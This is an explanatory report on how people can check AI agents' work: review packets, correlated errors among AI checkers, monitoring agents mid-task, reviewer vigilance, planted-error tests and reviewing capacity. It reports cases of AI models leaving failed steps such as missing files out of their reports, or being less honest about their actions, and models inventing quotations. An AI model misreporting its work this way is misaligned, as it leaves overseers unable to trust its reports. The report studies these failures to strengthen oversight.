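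Their own research shows why a list of passed tests isn't enough. Their agents produced mathematical limits on the answers to 289 test problems, and a checking program certified the limits for 269 of them. Another agent later found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the results passed a recheck. Nobody has shown any of the limits to be false, but the evidence for many of them was weaker than it had seemed. A packet should therefore explain what each test checks as well as whether the output passed.

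The packet also has to be short enough to read, unlike the full record in the Microsoft display experiment. The first page could list the brief, the failed steps and the doubts, and link to the full record.

Agents can write some of this themselves. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's advice for the model includes instructions to state any assumptions and to write a final report that someone who hasn't followed the work can understand. These instructions are easy to add, but they don't guarantee that the report is complete.

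### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Suppose the agent can't open the March file, calculates its average from the other five months, and doesn't mention the problem. The packet then lists no failed steps, so it looks more reassuring than one that disclosed the failure, and the reviewer may spend less time on a report that needs closer checking.

OpenAI found this kind of omission in its own models. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of whether they behave as intended, according to the company's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.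 Still, the omissions show that a more capable model can give a less complete account of its work.

In September, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

Software that the agent can't alter should therefore supply as much of the packet as possible. It can record which files the agent opened, which tests it ran and which steps produced errors. The failed attempt to open the March file would then appear in the packet whether or not the agent mentioned it. The software can also copy each supporting passage directly from the source, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's quotation.

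Such a record can't show a failure at something the agent never tried. If the agent never looked for passenger complaints, for example, the reviewer needs the brief and some knowledge of the subject to notice that complaints are missing.

*Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) describes how Fjell-Ljom, a small Norwegian newspaper, asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times, the summary contained quotations although the minutes had none. The content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. A simple check, in which the model reviewed the quotations in its own answer, reduced the problem.

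An ordinary program that searches the minutes for the exact words would be more reliable, and Vold says the paper prefers fixed rules wherever they work. The search wouldn't catch a real quotation that the model had attributed to the wrong speaker or taken out of context, so a person would still need to check for those errors.

### When an AI checker goes first

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model suggests headlines, search terms and similar details for them. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, this second model rejected roughly one attempt in six across the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner. The journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

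This order saves journalists from reading poor suggestions that a machine can catch. But the one-in-six figure doesn't measure how good the second model is, because the model may have rejected some good suggestions and accepted some faulty ones. To find out, the newsrooms would need people to judge random samples of both the rejected and the accepted suggestions.

The number of errors that get past both checks depends on whether the checks miss the same ones. In the invented example of 1,000 items, 50 are faulty. Suppose an AI checker catches 50% of the faulty items and a person working alone would catch 60%.

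| Arrangement | AI checker catches | Person then catches | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | – | 30 | 20 (40%) |
| Both, with independent misses | 25 | 15 | 10 (20%) |
| Both, if the person would catch everything the AI does | 25 | 5 | 20 (40%) |

If the AI checker and the person miss errors independently, the person catches 60% of the 25 errors that the AI checker lets through. Together they miss 50% × 40%, or 20%, of all the errors. But if the AI checker catches only errors that the person would have found anyway, adding it doesn't reduce the number that escape. It may still save time, since the person no longer has to deal with the 25 errors it caught.

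Most offices will probably fall somewhere between these cases. An employer can find out where it falls by giving the same set of known errors separately to the AI checker and the human reviewers, then measuring what share of the AI checker's misses the reviewers catch. In the example, they would catch 60% if the misses were independent and 20% if the overlap were complete.

The employer should repeat the test with reviewers who know that an AI checker has already approved the items, because knowing this may make them less careful. If they caught fewer than 20% of the errors the AI checker missed, the two checks together would let more errors through than a human reviewer working alone would.

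### Why several AI checkers can miss the same error

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more AI checkers is a less effective way to catch errors than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

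Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between two models' errors. If r is 0, the errors are independent and nine models are worth nine independent votes. If r is 1, the models always fail on the same items and are worth one vote. Kohli measured r at 0.39, so nine models are worth 9 ÷ 4.1, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even thousands of models would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

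All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In two further tests, the best single model beat the panel, although an employer would have to know in advance which model was best.

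Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old, and judging pairs of sentences is much simpler than reviewing a report. Kohli also deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers to a question. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two models that are each wrong 8% of the time, this means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

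Using models from different companies therefore gives less protection than it seems to. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. That is reasonable, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions would be.

Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's votes more independent. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding five smaller models that anyone can download raised that to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and those three 68.0%. An employer can't tell which panel will work best without testing them on its own material.

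Both papers compared models with each other, so they can't show how often a person misses the same errors as an AI checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect human reviewers to share fewer of an AI author's errors than another model would. But in their own project, agents found every known error before a person looked at the work. Nobody reviewed the same material independently, so the agents may have missed others.

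They suggest having experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, and repeating this whenever the models change. If the AI reviewers judge a kind of claim at least as well as people do, people can stop checking every claim of that kind. If a later sample shows the AI reviewers have become worse, people should go back to checking every claim of that kind. An employer could use the same rule to decide when an AI checker's approval is enough.

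### Checking while the agent works

Suppose the agent writing the night-bus report uploads passengers' travel records to a public website to make a map. The map and the report are both correct, so a reviewer who looks only at the finished work approves it, even though the records are already public.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking only an agent's outputs isn't enough, because agents can take harmful or irreversible actions before they finish. They add that output review misses some kinds of error, and that testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of steps an agent might take. They conclude that people need to assess what an agent does while it is working.

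Supervising an agent is hard because the person has to follow its plan, know what it has already done, and judge whether the next step is safe, while the record grows faster than anyone can read it. If the agent asks for approval too often, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who rely on agents gradually lose the skills they need to oversee them, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. Their evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation, early studies of chatbots, and users' own accounts, so how quickly this happens with agents is still uncertain.

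One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they must authorise. This difference makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Another objection is that better displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that displays can help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and that no display prevents fatigue after hours of approvals.

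Watching an agent work is also expensive. If an agent spends 40 minutes on each of 1,000 items a week, watching all of it would take 667 hours, compared with 167 hours for a 10-minute check of each finished item. At $53.33 an hour, watching would cost about $35,600 a week and checking about $8,900.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. Some found it hard to get an agent back on track once it went wrong, and one preferred to stop it and start again with new instructions. The developers put more effort into preparation, by agreeing on a plan with the agent, dividing the work into small pieces and listing things it must never delete.

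Reviewers spend less time if the agent stops only at a few important points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring a person's approval before consequential actions and grouping related actions so the person can judge them together. For the bus report, the agent could stop once after choosing its sources and assumptions, and again before sending anything outside the office. At two minutes each, the two stops would add 67 hours a week for 1,000 items. The first stop might save some of that time, because correcting a bad assumption is easier before the agent has built a report on it.

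Stops can also delay work for much longer than the checks themselves take. An agent that asks a question at six in the evening may wait until morning for an answer. OpenAI's guidance describes a tool that lets an agent ask a question and carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, according to Search Engine Journal. This suits a question about fuel costs, but an agent that is about to publish passenger records has to wait.

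An employer can reduce the number of stops for review by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can only read the ticket data and write a draft, checking the finished report will cover most of the risk. An agent that can send messages, spend money or change records needs closer control while it works, even if its finished reports are excellent.

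## Keeping reviewers attentive and measuring what they miss

Even a reviewer who knows the subject and has a good review packet may stop reading carefully after dozens of correct items in a row. An employer can make this less likely by changing how reviewers work and what it rewards them for. The employer also has to measure how many errors reviewers miss.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

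During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights for signs of German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more and more signals as the hours passed. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

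Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, this kind of decline usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

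People on a long watch often report fewer signals, both real and false. This suggests that they become more reluctant to speak up, perhaps because they have learned how rare real signals are. Researchers still disagree about how often people also become worse at telling the two apart, and Klein and Feltmate point out that some may have stopped looking. Making it quick and easy to query an item could help a reviewer who notices an odd figure but is reluctant to raise it, though not one who has stopped reading.

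People are more likely to miss rare targets, even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may be because players hardly knew what the rarest items looked like.

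People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this includes trained radiologists and airport screeners. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including forcing a delay before answering, splitting each image into two parts, and showing people which areas they hadn't yet looked at. A minimum time for each review therefore probably won't restore reviewers' attention by itself.

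### What carries over to text and code

Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, while a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between watching for brief signals and screening medical images. Reviewing a draft is closer to screening, so the experiments on rare targets are probably a better guide than those on long watches. But a reviewer has to understand a sentence to find what is wrong with it, which is different from looking for a shape in an image.

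Spelling mistakes are easier to catch than errors of meaning, which require the reader to connect several words or sentences, according to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*. In proofreading experiments, noise makes people worse at finding errors of meaning but not at finding spelling mistakes. If tiredness has the same effect, a reviewer whose attention has slipped may still correct typos but miss a conclusion that contradicts the figures, and the corrections would make the review look more careful than it was.

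In *Hacking The Human*, an experiment closer to office work, people handled emails that occasionally contained an attack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages. So the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely people are to miss one that gets through.

An AI checker could have the same effect on reviewers. If it removes 25 of the 50 faulty items in the invented example of 1,000 items a week, the share of faulty items in the reviewers' queue falls from 5% to 2.6%. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the faulty items they see than they did before the checker was added.

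Reviewers' expectations also affect what they look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of 32 participants changed their criteria when code was labeled as AI-written. Those with more trust in AI tended to expect fewer logical errors and more problems with the code's quality or consistency. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. It recommends automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones.

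Giving reviewers the uncertain items also makes errors more common in their queue. In the earlier example, where 10% of the uncertain items were faulty, a reviewer who read only those would encounter an error every 100 minutes on average, instead of every 200. Reviewers could check the random sample of confident items in short, separate sessions.

An employer can check whether its reviewers miss more errors as a long session goes on by comparing the share of known errors they catch in the first and last half hour. If the share falls, reviewers could switch to other work about every 30 minutes.

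### Why better agents make careful checking harder to reward

Careful checking takes effort, and a reviewer may gain nothing from it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the resulting problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

In a simple version, careful checking is worth a reviewer's effort when

error rate × detection rate × bonus > cost of effort

Suppose a reviewer considers a careful check worth the effort only for more than $1, and the check finds 60% of errors. If the employer pays a bonus for each error caught, the bonus must exceed about $33 to make careful checking worthwhile when 5% of items are faulty, and about $333 when 0.5% are.

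This arithmetic simplifies Bastani and Cachon's work. It assumes that reviewers care only about money, check either carefully or not at all, and find nothing without effort. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company may then rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

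The total cost depends on what the employer pays for. It could pay for each item that is correct after review, since it wants correct items. At a 5% error rate, a careful check raises the chance that an item is correct by only three percentage points, so the payment must again exceed $33 to make the effort worthwhile. But the employer would make that payment for nearly every item, including all those that were correct before review.

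| Agent's error rate | Payment needed | Weekly cost if paid for every correct item | Weekly cost if paid for every catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | About $32,700 | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | $333 | About $332,700 | $1,000 |

Paying for catches is therefore far cheaper, but someone has to confirm that each catch is genuine, or reviewers could earn money by inventing errors. The income is also irregular. At a 0.5% error rate, a careful reviewer who reads 180 items a week would earn a $333 bonus about once every two weeks, and might go a month without one. Reviewers who prefer a steady income would want a larger bonus to make up for this.

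Checking may also stop suddenly. In the simple version, a $40 bonus makes careful checking worthwhile at a 5% error rate but not at 4%, so a slightly better agent could lead a careful reviewer to stop checking altogether. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a more detailed model, where tiny differences in people's ability to verify AI work can lead to very different behaviour. The workers in this model have no automation bias, and they stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort.

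Real reviewers have other reasons to be careful, such as professional pride and the fear of seeing an error under their name. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but it may be less true of a surgeon than of someone paid by the item. Money alone may not be enough either, since the radar observers had strong motives and still missed submarines. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect.

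Employers can also make the problem worse by rewarding speed. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance services, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. A reviewer with a daily quota loses money by checking carefully, so the employer should remove that penalty before adding a bonus.

### Paying for errors with known answers

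Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects every payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the minimum payment grows at least as fast as the inverse of the AI's error rate, so it rises at least tenfold when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. More complicated schemes might slow the growth but can't stop it. Checking a random sample of ordinary items doesn't help, because nearly all of them are correct whether or not the reviewer read them. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another fails for the same reason.

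One way to keep reviewers attentive is to plant errors. For a small random share of items, the employer already knows the right answer but shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer, and it pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. A careful reviewer can then expect to earn bonuses no matter how good the AI becomes.

In the simple version, planting errors in another 2% of items raises the share of faulty items from 0.5% to 2.5%. The bonus needed falls from $333 to about $67. The reviewer with 180 items a week would earn a bonus roughly every two and a half days instead of every two weeks. If the employer pays only for planted errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, the bonus must exceed about $83, and that threshold would not change if the agent improved further.

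In the full model, reviewers choose how much effort to make instead of simply checking or not checking. They increase their effort until

planting rate × value of the bonus × extra detection from a little more effort = cost of that effort

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this equation. In the simplest case, reviewers' effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the planting rate multiplied by the value of the bonus. With planted errors in 2% of items and a bonus worth 30 units, effort is 0.6, and reviewers correct 60% of the AI's errors.

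The proof assumes that reviewers know the planting rate, the bonus and how much their effort improves detection, that they choose whatever benefits them most, and that they can't tell which items contain planted errors. It also assumes that full effort catches every error and that reviewers never damage correct work. These last two assumptions are unrealistic, because expert reviewers have missed most planted errors in experiments and reviewers sometimes reject good work. The scheme also does nothing to stop reviewers from rejecting too much, so an employer that uses it should track false alarms and could withhold bonuses from people who raise too many.

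Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in computer simulations, using an opinion survey and data on proteins. Simulated reviewers corrected AI-generated labels, and the researchers used the results to estimate averages and other statistics. For the same precision, the scheme cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. It still did better when the simulated reviewers responded more weakly to the bonus than the employer expected. But the simulated reviewers behaved as the theory assumes, so the savings don't show that real people would check more carefully.

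*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with a different kind of bonus, which varied with the situation. The bonuses improved the combined performance of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks and sometimes relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were. An employer that adds a bonus may therefore need more reviewing hours and will probably get some extra false alarms.

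### Whether planted errors keep people alert

Becker and colleagues tested planted targets without paying participants a bonus. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. The students raised hardly any false alarms with or without the extra images.

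In a third experiment, students looked for a T or an O, and planted targets raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted most often, but didn't look at more of each image.

The similarity between planted and real errors matters. When the researchers planted only one of the two letters, the students found more of that letter but no more of the other. If an employer plants only wrong numbers, its reviewers may become better at finding wrong numbers but no better at noticing missing warnings.

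The students also saw far more planted targets than most offices could use. In the first experiment, the share of images with a target rose from 10% to 25%. Planting errors in 2% of items might have little effect on alertness, but it could still show how many errors reviewers miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that other methods can help too.

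Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting images with known answers did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. Planting errors may still be cheaper, since it doesn't require a second person to read everything.

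Airports already do something similar. Many countries require software that adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they find it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

### Running a planted-error test

An employer can run a test without paying bonuses.

1. Choose realistic errors. The best source is the agent's own past mistakes, which reviewers can't distinguish from new ones by their style. Invented errors can fill the gaps, such as a changed date or a deleted safety warning. Each should be serious enough to need correction, and a specialist should confirm that a careful reader could find it with the material in the packet.
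2. Hide the errors in normal work. Put each one in a copy of a real draft and send the copy through the usual queue, with the usual deadline and packet. Spread the copies across days, reviewers and types of output. If they all arrive on Monday morning, reviewers will soon learn to be careful on Mondays.
3. Record catches and false alarms. A catch should mean that the reviewer identified the planted error, not that they rejected the draft because of a clumsy sentence. Include some drafts that specialists have confirmed as correct, so that any rejection of them counts as a false alarm.
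4. Remove every planted error before release. The publishing software should block the test copies even if a reviewer approves them, and someone should check that the number removed matches the number planted. The clean draft still needs its own review.

The employer should also keep test copies away from agents that read earlier drafts, because an agent might repeat a planted error in new work. The employer should never plant an error in software or medical instructions that are already in use.

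Planting 20 errors a week in a queue of 1,000 items adds about three hours of reviewing, or $178 at the earlier rate of $53.33 an hour. Preparing the errors costs extra.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If they catch 120 of 200, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. These intervals account only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to find than the agent's real ones, the estimate will be too high however many the employer plants.

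Detection rates estimated from small groups of errors are much less precise. If reviewers catch six out of ten omissions, their detection rate for omissions could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. The same uncertainty applies to a single reviewer who was shown ten errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run will, by chance, find four or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

The detection rate can also mislead if nobody counts false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose two people each judge 50 faulty drafts and 50 correct ones. One catches 30 errors and rejects two correct drafts, and the other catches 40 errors and rejects 15 correct drafts. At those rates, in a week with 50 faulty drafts and 950 correct ones, the stricter reviewer would catch ten more errors but raise 247 more false alarms. The employer might want the stricter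 reviewer for drug doses and the other for routine reports.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI checkers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and running the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

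### Estimating the misses from two reviewers

Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes the employer thought of. To estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, the employer can have two people review the same items separately and compare what they find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging the fish in one catch and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second.

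Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of the errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, then 24 errors must be 60% of the total, so the total is 40. The general formula is

estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors found by both

The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40 errors. The two reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so they both missed about four. The first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

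The formula assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both will probably find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the items contain 60 errors. Forty are wrong figures, which the first reviewer has a 75% chance of catching and the second a 60% chance. The other 20 are omissions, which neither notices. On average they would report the same numbers as above, 30 and 24 with 18 in common. The formula would still give a total of 40, but they would have missed 24 errors instead of four, and the first reviewer's detection rate would be 50% instead of 75%.

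More reviewers won't fix this if they all tend to miss the same kinds of errors, as Litvak's AI tools did with omissions. The employer should treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum and plant the kinds of errors that never appear on either list. A reviewer from another profession may also help, since a lawyer and an accountant are likely to overlook different things.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on quotations and the other on figures, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss almost nothing. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen each list without adding much to the overlap. A specialist should remove them before anyone calculates the estimate.

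The two people must work without seeing each other's notes, and they need enough errors to compare. At a 5% error rate, a sample with 40 errors would need about 800 items, and reviewing them a second time would cost about $7,100. At a 0.5% error rate, it would need 8,000 items and cost ten times as much. The method therefore suits agents that still make many mistakes. For a very accurate agent, planting errors is a cheaper way to test the reviewers.

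### Weaker signs of attention

Most employers already have records that give some indication of how carefully people review, but none of these can replace a test.

Time per item is the most useful measure, mainly because a very short time is hard to explain unless the reviewer skipped the check. Nobody can check a ten-page report in 15 seconds. Longer times are less informative because reviewers may spend some of the time fixing problems, as they probably did in the programming experiment. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, reviewers took longer over code labelled as AI-written without examining it more closely.

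Reader complaints can reveal errors that got past review, but they arrive late and leave out errors that readers can't recognise. A customer may notice a misspelt name but not an incorrect interest rate. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the work is accurate, though a rise in them deserves investigation.

The approval rate is harder to interpret, because it depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 4% of correct items will approve 93.2% of items when 5% are faulty and 95.4% when 1% are faulty, even though they are equally careful in both cases. A reviewer who approves everything for months should be tested, but approving everything could be reasonable if the agent almost never makes mistakes.

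The number of comments reviewers leave is also an imperfect measure of their attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human reviewers' comments on code in public AI research projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level. The researchers consider this suggestive evidence that reviewers were paying less attention. But the rate for changes made without AI also fell, to 46% of its earlier level, and even careful reviewers might leave fewer comments per line on longer or better-written changes.

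A reviewer's own confidence is the least useful sign unless it is compared with test results. Participants in the programming experiment were confident in most of the cases where they had missed a defect. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests asking reviewers how confident they are and comparing their answers with their accuracy. High confidence with low accuracy may mean that they trust the AI too much.

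### What reviewers may object to

Reviewers may reasonably object that planted errors are deceptive, because the employer gives them false work and lets them believe it is real. The best reply is to announce the programme, explain its purpose and hide only which items are tests. This openness needn't weaken the effect. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, reviewers have to know the planting rate and the bonus for the bonus to motivate them.

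Announcing the tests may lead reviewers to be more careful during a test period than at other times, which would make the measured detection rate too high. Spreading a few tests throughout the year reduces this problem because it leaves no untested period in which reviewers can relax.

Reviewers might also start to dismiss real errors as tests. The employer should tell them to treat every error as real, and should reveal a planted one as soon as they report it. Without a quick reveal, a reporter might also embarrass the newspaper by phoning a council official about a figure that the newspaper itself had changed.

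The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A record of every error a person missed could affect their pay or get them fired, and they may have missed the errors because the employer gave them too many items to review. Coney recommends sharing anonymized test results with the whole team. This lets people learn from the misses without exposing anyone, and it shows managers whether the review process works.

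However, an employer can't use anonymous results to identify a reviewer who needs help or to pay individual bonuses. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme involves monitoring, and call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for people's autonomy. *When Thinking Pays Off* goes further, arguing that workers should help decide how to balance accuracy, mental effort and pay.

A reasonable compromise is to start with team results and use individual results only for training, once each person has seen enough planted errors for their results to be reliable. The employer could let reviewers see their own results and challenge any test they consider unfair, for example because the packet lacked a document they needed. It should also count test items as part of the normal workload. Otherwise reviewers will have less time for real items, and the test may cause some of the misses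 it is supposed to measure.

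## Matching reviewing time to the volume of output

In the example of 1,000 items a week, checking each item for 10 minutes takes 167 hours. Six reviewers who each review for 30 hours a week supply 180 hours, so they are busy 93% of that time. Adding 20 planted errors a week raises that to 94%. At 1,080 items, the reviewers have no spare time even without the planted errors, and above that the backlog of unread items grows every week.

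An employer can add 80 items a week by starting another agent. Hiring and training another reviewer may take months.

### Why queues grow before the hours run out

Work doesn't arrive evenly. If the agents finish little on Tuesday morning, the reviewers run out of things to read, and they can't save the idle hour for Thursday afternoon, when 60 items arrive together.

A team with little spare time also recovers slowly from an absence. At 1,000 items a week, the six reviewers have time for 80 more. If one is away for a week, the other five can check only 900 items, and the full team needs more than a week to clear the remaining 100. At 1,050 items a week, the same absence leaves 150 unread, which take five weeks to clear. If the sixth reviewer leaves permanently and is not replaced, the backlog grows every week at either volume.

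Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI's work:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of reviewing time in use, and c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). The formula treats the team as one fast reviewer, so six people who each take 10 minutes per item count as one person who takes 1 minute 40 seconds. The table assumes that items arrive at random and c is 1. It counts only reviewers' working hours.

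| Items per week | Reviewers busy | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 74% | 5 minutes |
| 900 | 83% | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| 1,050 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 1,070 | 99% | 3 hours |
| 1,080 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 800 items to 900 adds about three minutes to the wait, while going from 1,050 to 1,070 adds two hours. The waits will be longer if agents deliver their work in large batches.

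Uneven review times also lengthen the queue. If every item takes exactly 10 minutes to review, the average wait at 1,000 items a week is about 10 minutes. If nine items in ten take 6 minutes and the tenth takes 46, the average review still takes 10 minutes, but the average wait rises to 25 minutes because everything behind a long item has to wait for it.

Errors that get past review can also use up the spare time. In the example, 20 errors a week get through. If all of them come back as complaints or repairs, and each takes the reviewers 40 minutes, they use up the team's 13 spare hours. Bartolucci and Vivo show that an AI tool can in this way shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. But if people were nearly overloaded when they did the work by hand, even a modest time saving can shorten the queue a great deal. An AI tool relieves an overloaded team only if checking and repairs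 together take less human time than the old way of working did.

Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Every extra minute on one item delays all the items behind it, so a reviewer who takes the delay into account will let more doubtful items through as the queue grows. The model assumes an idealised reviewer, but one company's records show a similar pattern.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

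In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The unnamed company set no limit on spending on AI tools. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. The order itself had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. Output was also rising across the company for other reasons, so the more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised it by roughly half. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect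 is uncertain.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The amount to read therefore grew more than the number of changes did.

The company's total volume rose 3.1 times, while the number of people acting as reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with AI review.

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
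|---|---|---|
| Volume of changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Multiplying these shares by the volume of changes gives rough counts. For every 100 changes before the order, people commented on 39 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, the volume had grown to 310, of which people commented on about 65 and left about 99 unreviewed. Reviewers were therefore commenting on more changes, but the number that no other person had looked at had grown ninefold.

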